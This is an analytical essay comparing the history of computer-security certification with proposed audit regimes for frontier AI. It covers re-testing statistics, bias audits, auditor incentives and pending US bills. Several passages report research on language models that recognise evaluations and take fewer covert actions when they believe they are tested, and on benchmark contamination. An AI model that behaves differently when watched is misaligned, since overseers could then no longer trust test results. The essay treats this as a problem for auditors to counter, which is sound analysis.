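Anderson describes bank vaults that are certified to resist attack for ten minutes, but that a modern angle grinder can open in much less. Laboratories in some countries, including Germany, have withdrawn certificates as attacks improved, but American laboratories seem reluctant to do so, perhaps because they fear lawsuits. A rule that withdrew certificates automatically would help, because no auditor would have to decide to offend a client.

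A certificate's lapse protects customers only if someone notices the change and tells them. The company using the email agent may not know that its provider has replaced the model. The conditions also omit any assumption the auditors didn't think to write down. If the conditions are too strict, the certificate could lapse every 12 days, and customers would soon ignore the notices.

### Different checks at different speeds

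Brundage and colleagues would check each aspect of a company as often as it tends to change. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing aspects, such as governance and safety culture, in depth. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and automated tools would continuously monitor the behaviour of the company's models and the settings of its systems.

Whether a change counts as material would then depend on what the auditors are watching. Examples might include a new rule on who can approve a release, if they are watching governance, or a refusal rate that moves outside a set range, if they are watching a deployed model. This plan could still miss a change that triggers no review. Nobody at Anthropic noticed the gap in its classifiers for eleven months, so a rule requiring the company to report such incidents would not have helped during that time.

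Automated re-testing can cut *d* from weeks to hours, but it takes many tests to detect a change in a low failure rate. Suppose a model fails 1 test in 1,000 and each new version faces 3,000 tests. Evaluators expect three failures and set an alarm at seven or more, which chance alone would produce about 3% of the time. If the true failure rate doubles, the expected number rises to six, and the alarm will miss the change about 61% of the time. With 30,000 tests and an alarm at 42 failures, it would miss a doubling only about 1% of the time.

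Small declines can also add up. If evaluators compare each version only with the one before and accept a 10% rise in the failure rate, eight versions could raise it by

1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1 times.

At Google's autumn pace, that would take just over three months. Japan's rule of comparing each version with the original would catch this.

Automated re-testing treats a change as material when a test result falls outside the agreed limits, so it can only detect changes that the tests measure. A new model may have a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for, or it may detect that it is being tested and behave differently at other times. Human testers would still have to look for new problems whenever a model gained new abilities, even if it passed all the old tests.

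Monitoring real use can find some of these problems. In 1991, a National Academies committee proposed evaluating systems after customers had installed them, so that products would reach the market sooner and improve with experience. Ordinary field testing would cover bug fixes, and an extra design review would cover new functions. The committee thought this would handle new releases more easily than RAMP, but accepted that early customers would have less protection. That trade-off may be reasonable for a chatbot that gives poor travel advice, but it is a bad one for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, since the first failure may be a disaster.

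### Certifying the process

Evaluators could also certify how a company develops and updates its products. Anderson argues that assurance is increasingly about how long and how diligently a vendor will patch its system. An industry document, ISCI WG1's *proposal for new SAR components and Packages in CC for Patch Management*, would add patching requirements to the certification of both products and development sites. Patel suggests certifying the process that produces each version and evaluating a sample of those versions, but says no scheme has a workable form of this yet.

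Under such a certificate, a new model trained and tested by the approved procedure would not be a material change, while a new training method, a different source of data or the removal of a safety test would be. This would suit frequent releases, but models outside the sample would go unchecked. That is a bigger problem for AI than for ordinary software, because a developer can follow the training procedure carefully and still get a model with an unexpected fault.

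Boeing's regulator had let the company's engineers do much of the certification work, but after the crashes it resumed checking each newly built 737 Max itself. RAMP also relied on the vendor's own analysts, and it reduced a similar risk by having them defend every new version before outsiders. An AI scheme that relied on a company's own staff would need outside auditors who could pick any version and repeat the tests.

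Patel also suggests certifying a small, stable core and letting the rest of the product change. In the email agent, the core could be the code that enforces the agent's permissions. Evaluators would not have to re-examine that code each time the model changed, but they would still have to test each new model's replies.

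## Does certification make products safer or only produce paperwork?

A certificate is of little use if certified products are no safer than others, even if it keeps pace with every release. In the best data on the Common Criteria, products that underwent stricter evaluation had less severe flaws, but barely fewer of them. The evidence on AI is more limited. Few employers visibly followed one audit law, and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

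### Matching certificates to known flaws

In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates and wrote a program to find which of the products had publicly known vulnerabilities. The US government's National Vulnerability Database lists such flaws and names the affected products in a standard format. The program linked a listed product's flaws to a certificate if the two had the same vendor and main version numbers and the product's name was close to the certificate's title.

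The researchers checked the program's matches for 100 certificates by hand, and 89% of the matches were right. The program found a matching product for 684 certificates, and 362 of those had at least one known vulnerability, which is 53% of the matched certificates and 7% of all certificates. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how many certified products have flaws. The 7% figure counts every unmatched product as flawless, while the 53% figure leaves out products that are missing from the database, often because nobody has reported a flaw in them.

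The researchers then compared each product's assurance requirements with the vulnerabilities that became public while its certificate was valid. They used Spearman's ρ, which compares rankings. It is −1 if products with higher requirements always rank lower for vulnerabilities, and 0 if the rankings show no tendency either way.

| Requirement | ρ with the number of vulnerabilities | ρ with their average severity |
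| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation Assurance Level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Control of changes | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Functional specification | −0.06 | −0.24 |

Products with a higher EAL did not have noticeably fewer vulnerabilities, but their vulnerabilities tended to be less severe. The correlation between EAL and severity was modest, at −0.28. Squared, that is about 0.08, so EAL accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in the severity rankings.

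The link may also have other causes. A small, specialised device at EAL5 might have milder flaws because it does less than an operating system at EAL2. More people look for flaws in popular products. The program also counted flaws in parts of a product that the evaluators never examined, as with a network camera whose evaluation assumed that no attacker could reach its local network.

Smart cards are the largest gap in the data. The researchers left them out of this analysis because the industry rarely reports flaws to the database. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) later found that smart cards hold 72% of the active certificates at EAL4 or above, so the correlations provide little evidence about the top of the scale.

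The study also has no comparison group of similar products without certificates. At most, it compares the types of mistake found in certified products with those in open-source software, and the overall mix was much the same. Buffer overflows and poor input checking were the most common mistakes in certified products.

### ROCA

Infineon, a German company, made security chips with a software library that generated RSA keys. An RSA public key contains the product *N* = *p* × *q* of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who can work out *p* and *q* can forge the owner's digital signature. The library chose its primes with the formula

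*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537ᵃ mod *M*),

where *M* is a fixed product of small primes and only *k* and *a* vary. This leaves far fewer possibilities than a random choice of primes would. In 2017 a team that included two of the sec-certs researchers showed how to recover the secret primes from the public key alone. The flaw became known as ROCA.

Patel points out that evaluators had certified the chips as able to resist attackers with high attack potential, the top grade. The keys worked, so a functional test would not have exposed the flaw. A statistical check of the public keys would have, but only if someone had thought to look for that pattern.

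Certification also helped the flaw spread. A card maker that builds on a certified chip only has to prove that it uses the chip correctly, so the card's evaluators don't examine the chip again. Seventy-seven other certified products depended, directly or indirectly, on one certified chip with the faulty library. In November 2023, the ten most widely used components affected 23% of all smart cards with valid certificates.

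The paperwork did prove useful after researchers discovered the ROCA vulnerability. A memo to EU governments in June 2017 named two affected products. Estonia's identity cards used a different chip with the same library, and the Estonian government learned of the danger only in early September, shortly before local elections with online voting. Certification documents record which library a chip contains and which chip a card is built on. The sec-certs program used these documents to link 16 certificates to ROCA and find another 119 that refer to those 16.

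Public documents also helped explain a later smart card flaw, Minerva. The security target of a component inside the card described two sets of cryptographic functions, a secure one and a fast one without the same protection. The card's developers had probably used the fast set by mistake.

### The PIN pad and the paperclip

Other attacks on evaluated products were physical rather than mathematical. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, describe the Ingenico i3300, a device on which shoppers type their PINs. An attacker could cut a small hole in its case, hook a paperclip onto a line that carried PINs and card details unencrypted, and hide the recording equipment in a compartment at the back. Criminals were carrying out similar attacks before the researchers published theirs.

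According to Anderson and Fuloria's *Certification and Evaluation*, the protection profile for these devices required that tampering with one cost an attacker at least $25,000.

The device Patel calls certified never had a Common Criteria certificate. A licensed laboratory had evaluated it under a scheme run by the British banks' trade association, and no government body had reviewed the result. The association described such devices as "Common Criteria evaluated", and few shopkeepers would notice the difference between "evaluated" and "certified". Murdoch and colleagues could not find out which laboratory had done the work, and they were refused the report when they asked for it.

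The case is therefore weak evidence against the full procedure, which includes a government review and a published report, and better evidence of what can happen without them. An AI company that announces an "independent evaluation" but names no evaluator and publishes no report gives its customers about as little information.

### How evaluations miss flaws

Some evaluation work improves only the documents. The Orange Book required little design documentation at C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s evaluators were demanding more because they could not otherwise understand the products. Vendors hired people to write the extra documentation, which Lipner recalls satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the developers.

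Patel saw much the same thing more than thirty years later. A vendor might assemble its functional specification from datasheets, so that it describes the product's purpose rather than how its interfaces behave. The laboratory sends the document back until it passes, but the product doesn't change.

Vendors can also deal with a known flaw through paperwork alone. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance updates for products found to have a vulnerability after certification. One update revised the manual to ensure that a vulnerable feature stayed switched off. Several declared the flaw outside the target of evaluation and gave the reasons in a confidential report.

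The search for vulnerabilities is narrower than buyers may expect. In the evaluations Patel describes, evaluators search public sources for known flaws that might apply to the product, then try to exploit them as an attacker with basic attack potential would. They can't look up the flaws of an old encryption library if they don't know the product contains it. They also miss flaws published after the search.

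The method has no step for finding flaws that nobody has described before. How far evaluators look for them depends on their skill, curiosity and remaining time. Patel calls this class of failure E7 and reports less first-hand experience of it than of the others. The search still has some value, because evaluators with an honest list of components can reliably catch known flaws in them.

The vendor also chooses and pays the laboratory, so it can look for one that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. Governments try to prevent this by licensing the laboratories and reviewing their reports. But Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had ever lost its licence, and laboratories with high standards complained of losing business.

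Anderson and Fuloria recount a dispute from the late 1990s that suggests why governments hesitate to challenge the laboratories they license. Britain and Germany objected that French proposals for digital tachographs, which record truck drivers' hours, were insecure. The French wrote a protection profile that suited their industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. The British government accepted the result rather than challenge one of its own licensed laboratories, which would have damaged confidence in the whole system.

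Standards differ between countries as well. Anderson's *Assurance and Sustainability* describes German evaluations as almost impossibly difficult and those in Spain and Hungary as easy. Data on smart cards only partly support this ranking. German and Dutch rules call for reassessing a card's certified components every 18 months. Janovsky and colleagues found components with certificates older than that in 1% of Dutch cases, 23% of German ones and 57% of Spanish ones, although some reassessments may be unpublished.

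If a certificate is too easy to get, it can even attract the worst sellers. Suppose it brings a seller extra business worth *B*, and getting it costs a careful seller *g* and a careless one *b*. Buyers can tell the two apart by the certificate only if

*g* < *B* < *b*.

If *b* is also below *B*, the careless seller will buy certification too. Ben Edelman found in 2006 that this had happened with the TRUSTe privacy seal, which cost dishonest websites less than reforming would have. Moore's *Economics* reports that 5.4% of the certified sites distributed spam or malware, compared with 2.5% of all sites.

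### Why the United States gave up on EALs

In the late 1990s, independent researchers began finding flaws in commercial software as a business. According to Lipner, their work showed that evaluated products fared no better under attack than others. By 2005 some national schemes had begun to doubt the method, and those doubts led the US scheme to replace EALs with exact conformance.

In March 2014, the US scheme also stopped broad evaluations of general-purpose operating systems, the task the Orange Book was written for. It said their security benefit did not justify the cost. From then on, evaluators would run only tightly specified tests of particular features.

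The sec-certs results, which appeared nine years later, count against the view that the depth of an evaluation makes no difference. But they don't show that the decision was wrong, because somewhat milder flaws may not be worth an evaluation that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, especially for an operating system that changes every month.

Anderson argues that outside Europe, vendors have taken control of the replacement profiles and use them for marketing. Japanese firms, for example, sell certified fax machines that don't encrypt faxes.

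### What certification did achieve

Opinions of the Orange Book's lower classes are mixed. In the National Academies' *Summary of a Workshop on Software Certification and Dependability* (2004), a panelist says of the C2 rating that "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't". Lipner is more positive. Most major vendors sought the rating for their operating systems, and the features it required, including access control for individual users and audit logs, are common today. Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added these features anyway.

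If the Orange Book did cause the change, it did so through its list of required features, which a scheme based only on assurance levels would lack.

High assurance has survived mainly in smart cards and similar devices. About 97% of certified smart cards are at EAL4 or above. In 2020, 85 of the 1,472 products with Common Criteria certificates had EAL6 or higher. Payment industry rules and electronic signature laws require evaluated products. In Anderson's view, SOG-IS, a group of European officials, also kept the evaluations honest for a while. A card does only a few fixed jobs, so evaluators can examine it far more thoroughly than an operating system.

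This market shows that vendors will pay for deep scrutiny under the right conditions. But it is unclear how much safer the scrutiny makes the cards, because so few of their flaws reach the public database.

### Bias audits in New York

Governments have required few AI audits. One of the first laws to do so was New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen job candidates must have an independent auditor measure the tool's bias. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates the ratio of selection rates between groups, which was 0.7 for the CV-screening tool in the earlier example. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

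For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law. An employer needs an audit only if its tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the employer decides for itself whether it does. A missing report could mean that the employer had no such tool, had decided that the law did not apply, or had ignored it.

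In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported on the city's enforcement. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied largely on complaints, and it had received only two in two years. Few applicants can complain about a tool if nobody told them it had assessed them.

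These findings concern how few audits became public, so they can't show whether the audits that took place made hiring fairer. But they suggest that an audit requirement has little effect if companies decide whether it applies to them and officials rarely check.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate establishes

Companies can also seek an AI certificate voluntarily. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation manages its AI. The company chooses which of its activities the certificate will cover and justifies leaving out any of the controls listed in the standard. Outside auditors read its documents, interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a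 lighter audit each year.

A certificate shows that the company had the procedures the standard requires and that the auditors saw evidence of their use. The standard sets no limit on how often a model may fail, so a company can be certified without its models passing any particular test. A company selling a program that summarises patients' notes could decide that one wrong summary in ten is acceptable, measure the errors carefully, review them every quarter and still qualify. A hospital considering the program would need to ask the company for its error rate.

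Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. The company later went eleven months without noticing a gap in its misuse classifiers. A certificate can't replace testing a safeguard, though good procedures make regular testing more likely.

### Training for the test

Test results can also mislead if a model has been trained on the questions. Developers can do this deliberately, or by accident when they collect training data from the internet, where public tests circulate. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compared models' results on a popular public test with their results on new questions written in the same style. Some families of models did clearly worse on the new questions, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models did about equally well on both.

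A developer can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points above their true level on average. An auditor who sees only that score would overrate the model, even though nobody cheated on the test.

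### Models that recognise a test

A product may also behave differently during a test than in normal use. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less during them, which regulators exposed in 2015. A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to, because test scenarios often look artificial.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models a mixture of test conversations and real ones. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. Recognising a test does not prove that a model acts on it, but Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that models took fewer covert actions when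 they believed someone was testing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose an AI system misbehaves in a fraction *m* of real tasks, recognises a fraction *r* of tests and never misbehaves in those. Evaluators will then see misbehaviour at a rate of

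(1 − *r*) × *m*.

In an earlier example, 3,000 tests without a failure ruled out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. If the model recognises 90% of the tests as tests, the same result rules out only a rate above 1 in 100. If it recognises all of them, the result provides no evidence about real use. Nobody knows the share of tests recognised, *r*, precisely for any model.

A firewall's customers can normally reproduce the conditions of its evaluation by following the requirements for the evaluated configuration. But if an AI model behaves differently when a task looks like an evaluation, its customers can't reproduce those conditions, because they can't make their work look like an evaluation every time they use the model.

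### Would the proposed protections work?

Brundage and colleagues want audit criteria protected, and one way to do this is to keep tests private. Private tests are harder to memorise, as the new arithmetic questions showed. But if auditors send their questions to a model through the company's own servers, the company can record them, so a test may stay private only until its first use. Secrecy also does little against test recognition, because a model can recognise an artificial scenario it has never seen before. To counter recognition, auditors would need more realistic tests, records of real use or a way to suppress the model's awareness of being tested.

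Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors widen the scope of an audit. This addresses the weakness behind ROCA and the paperclip, where evaluators needed to consider an attack that was not on their list. But when the fee is fixed, every extra question costs the auditor money, and a company may not rehire an auditor who asks too many. The freedom to widen an audit is therefore more useful if the company doesn't control the auditor's pay.

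The best evidence on how auditors are paid comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with several hundred factories, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid the auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely than those under the usual system to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The better auditing also led factories to cut their pollution.

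The experiment changed several things at once, so the payment method may not explain all of the improvement. A second team could also measure the same chimney to find the correct value, whereas it is much harder to check a claim that a model has no hidden aims. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. In the meantime, they propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs.

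AI auditors would not be fully independent even if companies did not pay them, because an evaluator such as METR would still depend on the company for access. The Orange Book's government evaluators avoided both problems, but they were slow.

Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. In its 2023 inspections, the board found that auditors had too little evidence for their opinions in about 46% of the audits it reviewed. It selects many audits because they look risky, so the figure overstates how common weak audits are. Inspectors can evidently find weak audits that investors could not have recognised from the published opinions, but two decades of inspections have not eliminated such audits.

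The Common Criteria schemes had the power to withdraw a laboratory's licence too, but they seem never to have used it. Routine re-checks would make an overseer less dependent on scandals. Suppose an audit firm does 20 audits a year and one in five is careless. If the overseer repeats two of them each year, chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one careless audit within three years is about

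1 − 0.8⁶ = 74%.

With one repeat a year, it would be 49%. These figures assume that the second team always recognises careless work, which requires the same access to the AI company that the first team had.

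## Why would a developer seek a higher level?

A deeper evaluation takes more of a vendor's money and time, so the vendor has to expect something in return. The designers of the Orange Book thought customers would reward vendors by buying products in higher classes, but few customers did.

### Seventy-six evaluations

The Computer Security Center expected vendors to get their existing products rated C2, then quickly add labels and mandatory access control to reach B1. Its staff nicknamed B1 "mandatory access control training wheels" because they thought vendors would soon move on to B2 and above. They also assumed that ordinary companies would come to want mandatory controls, which would have given vendors a much larger market than the military.

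The figures that Lipner gives for 1984 to 1998 show how far vendors climbed.

| Class | Evaluations, 1984–1990 | Evaluations, 1991–1998 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C2 | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| B1 | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| B2, B3 and A1 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| All classes | 20 | 56 | 76 |

These are counts of evaluations, so a product is counted again for each new version that earned a rating. Only 15 of the 76 were at B2 or above, and several of those were repeat evaluations of two systems, Honeywell's SCOMP and Secure Xenix. According to Lipner, no vendor started a new system for those classes in the 1990s.

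One reason was that few people wanted mandatory access control. By 1990 it was clear that commercial customers would not use it, and even the military had trouble with it. In a Navy email experiment, a system built on the mandatory rules was almost unusable. Under those rules, someone who has just read a Secret message can't answer an unclassified one from the same session. Designers could exempt trusted programs from the rules, but each exemption weakened the mathematical argument that the system was secure.

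In 1990, Digital Equipment, then one of the largest computer makers, cancelled a system designed for A1 because the market was too small. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, a Unix system for PCs, in the mid-1980s. It later stopped selling the system and gave it to a consulting company founded by Steve Walker, the official behind the evaluation strategy.

A vendor might stop at C2 even if some buyers want more. Suppose 100 government offices would each bring the vendor $1 million in profit. Ninety accept a C2 product and ten insist on B2. If getting from C2 to B2 costs $15 million, the vendor loses $5 million by serving those ten. If a rival also reaches B2 at the same cost and wins half of those ten offices, each company loses $10 million.

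The Pentagon formally required the higher classes, but offices could avoid the requirement. Under the Yellow Book, an office that let people without clearances use a machine holding Secret data normally needed B3. If the office kept those people off the machine, its risk index fell to 0 and C2 was sufficient. Buying a second, ordinary machine for the uncleared users could be cheaper than buying a B3 system, and it was easier because so few B3 systems existed.

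### "C2 by '92"

In the late 1980s the Center began to focus on C2. A government committee had issued a policy in 1987 that required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems, and the Center promoted it with the slogan "C2 by '92". Vendors completed about three evaluations a year up to 1992 and nearly eight a year from 1993 to 1998. Most vendors submitted their standard operating system, so government buyers eventually found it hard to get a commercial system without a C2 evaluation.

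Lipner thinks the policy worked, and the delay is consistent with that, since evaluations could take years. But B1 evaluations grew more than C2 evaluations, which a rule requiring C2 cannot explain. Lipner warns that repeat evaluations exaggerate the growth at B1. Some of that growth may also have come from the 1988 directive that made the Yellow Book binding, because an office with a risk index of 1 usually needed a B1 system.

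Vendors mostly supplied only the level that a buyer or a rule required. The smart card market, where industry rules and laws require evaluation, fits this pattern at higher assurance levels.

### Who is asking for AI assurance?

The White House has made the most visible request. The six companies that signed its September accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By the same date, they will form internal teams to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by the end of January.

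These promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. A few weeks of black-box testing by any outsider could satisfy the accord, whereas "C2 by '92" at least specified which Orange Book class a system had to meet.

Government purchasing could create a more definite demand. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, sketches a scheme that would authorise AI developers to sell to federal agencies. The scheme would extend FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use. Developers would need periodic security audits by an outside assessor, and the requirements would depend on how sensitive the data was and how much harm a failure could do.

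Like "C2 by '92", the sketch would affect only companies that want government business, and very strict requirements might drive some of them away. In the 1990s other customers benefited too, since the evaluated product was usually the one on general sale. But AI companies can sell agencies a separate government version, and the public would learn little about the ordinary version from a certificate for the government one.

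Insurers have a financial interest in learning how risky a system is. Suppose an insurer offers a company $50 million of cover and doesn't know whether the yearly chance of a full claim is 1% or 3%. The expected yearly cost is either $500,000 or $1.5 million. An audit that established which figure was right could change the premium by about $1 million a year, roughly the estimated cost of an AAL-2 audit. For $1 million of cover, the difference would be only $20,000, which wouldn't pay for even the cheapest AAL audit.

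Some insurers have responded to this uncertainty by excluding AI from their coverage. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, instead combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard. But insurance gives little help with the largest risks. An insurer pays only up to the policy's limit, so it has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion.

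Business customers also care most about their own losses. A company that buys an email agent has good reason to pay for tests of whether strangers can extract its customers' records. It has much less reason to pay for an audit of whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon, because almost all the victims would be people outside the company.

The remaining possible incentive is the law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but it does not require them to use any. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will matter well beyond the state. The EU requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them but sets no assurance level, and the American review under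 Executive Order 14409 is voluntary.

A developer can also seek more scrutiny than anyone requires, as Anthropic did when it gave METR wide internal access in October. Reputation, or a belief that the scrutiny is useful, can therefore lead a company to seek a somewhat higher level, but a company that does so voluntarily can later return to a lower one.

### The proposals in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would make outside evaluation compulsory. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table adds a draft that Anthropic has been circulating, with details that The Next Web reported in October.

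| Proposal | Who would evaluate | What the government could do | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards | Rep. Lori Trahan's bill; not law |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approve or refuse advanced models before release | Sen. Adam Schiff's bill; not law |
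| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside AI companies | Set safety standards, block release and limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators, who would need no licence | Block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Leaked in October; Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part on state laws |

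The SAFE AI Act would give evaluators the deepest access. They would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, which is closer to AAL-3's continuous scrutiny than to a short audit. Hashim and colleagues consider the act the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. At this autumn's pace, developers could release many new models in that time.

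In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that Anthropic's draft is much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and could make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. If evaluators need no licence, a developer can look for the least demanding evaluator, as vendors could with Common Criteria laboratories.

The original FRONTIER Act, from July, has the clearest scale of requirements. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes three tiers, each of which keeps the duties of the one below.

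| Tier | Which developers | What outsiders would check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Nothing in advance; the developer publishes a report on each new model |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Whether the developer complies with its own safety framework, once a year |
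| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion | Whether the framework and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, continuously |

The annual compliance audit in the second-highest tier resembles a Common Criteria evaluation against a security target, since the company writes most of the framework that the auditor checks it against. The government would set minimum requirements for what a company must promise in its framework. In the top tier, a licensed verifier would also judge whether the promises were good enough. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

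"Acceptable" here means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether they do, much as evaluators and vendors disagreed about "named objects", but the verifiers would be disagreeing about the main question.

The tiers also depend on a developer's size instead of the danger its model poses, whereas a vendor's size made no difference under the Yellow Book. Size is easy to check and indicates who can afford an audit. But a company that had spent $900 million on a model that could help amateurs make weapons would face no outside audit, even though a larger company with a harmless model would face one every year.

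Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the July bill, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows it pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. It would stop states from adding their own rules on audits and incident reports. Trahan's revision drops that restriction, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original with Trahan, has not joined it. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce both bills in the next Congress.

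### What makes a requirement hold

Passing a law would not be enough, as New York's rule on hiring tools showed. Mitch and colleagues studied seven American schemes that enforce security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They identify four elements that such a scheme needs:

- an organisation with the authority, money and expertise to run it;
- security requirements that tell companies what to do;
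- a way to verify compliance, such as audits or inspections;
- penalties for companies that don't comply, or benefits they can lose.

Schemes that were weak in any of these achieved less compliance and left more security gaps. Mitch and colleagues also recommend proportionality (matching the requirements to a company's risk and to what it can manage) and consulting the companies affected.

"C2 by '92" had all four elements. The Center ran the evaluations, the Orange Book set the requirements, government staff checked the products, and a vendor without a C2 rating could lose sales. The White House accord has a task force and will soon have auditors, but each company writes its own standards and faces no penalty under the accord for ignoring them.

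The July FRONTIER Act is strong on penalties, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and up to $10 million for defying an emergency order. Its weak point may be the office that would implement it. The essay *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office* makes that criticism in its title. The office would have only 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, the licensing rules for verifiers and the test for which changes to a model count as substantial.

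Mitch and colleagues rate four approaches on the security they would achieve, likely compliance and the burden on industry. Government-enforced standards rate high on all three, and federal purchasing rates medium. An industry-run certificate rates medium-low on security and compliance but imposes little burden, and self-regulation rates low on all three. These ratings are judgements based on case studies and interviews, and they concern protecting models from theft and misuse more than whether the models behave well. The Orange Book's history fits the medium rating for purchasing, since the C2 rule changed what most vendors sold but did not get them to build anything very secure.

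### Few developers and larger stakes

Lipner concludes that the government was too small a customer to change how vendors built their products. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, however, so a law could affect most of the industry by regulating six or ten of them. Officials could also get to know each company far better than the Center's evaluators knew the computer makers of the 1980s.

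An AI model can also harm people who never bought it, for example by helping an attacker shut down a hospital. When a military system leaked secrets, the buyer suffered, yet military buyers still rarely paid for B2 or above. AI customers therefore have even less reason to demand a high assurance level than the Pentagon had, which strengthens the case for a legal requirement.

The largest developers can afford the fees. A company that just qualifies for FRONTIER's "large" tier spends about $330 million a year on AI development, so an AAL-2 audit at $1 million would add 0.3% to that. For a start-up that spends $5 million a year, the same audit would add 20%. A requirement without tiers could drive small companies out of the market.

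For large developers, delay is a bigger concern than the audit fee. If a new model would earn $10 million a day, a 30-day wait before release postpones $300 million of revenue, which is 300 times a $1 million audit fee. A developer is therefore likely to accept an audit that runs alongside its work and to resist one that must finish before release, even though the latter gives the public more protection from a dangerous model.

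There may also be too few auditors to meet a sudden rise in demand. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece supporting an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act, points out that the strongest independent work comes from a few small organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which depend on the access they can negotiate. It also argues that nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to count a model as safe. If Congress required AAL-3 tomorrow, the largest developers could pay for an audit at that level but might find nobody able to carry it out.

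The current market gives auditors little reason to expand. If each of the accord's six signatories bought one AAL-1 audit a year, they would spend a total of $1.8 million to $3.6 million. An auditor that lost one of those clients would lose a sixth of the market. That makes it hard to tell a client that its safeguards are inadequate, so the July FRONTIER Act would have Congress's own auditors report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent.
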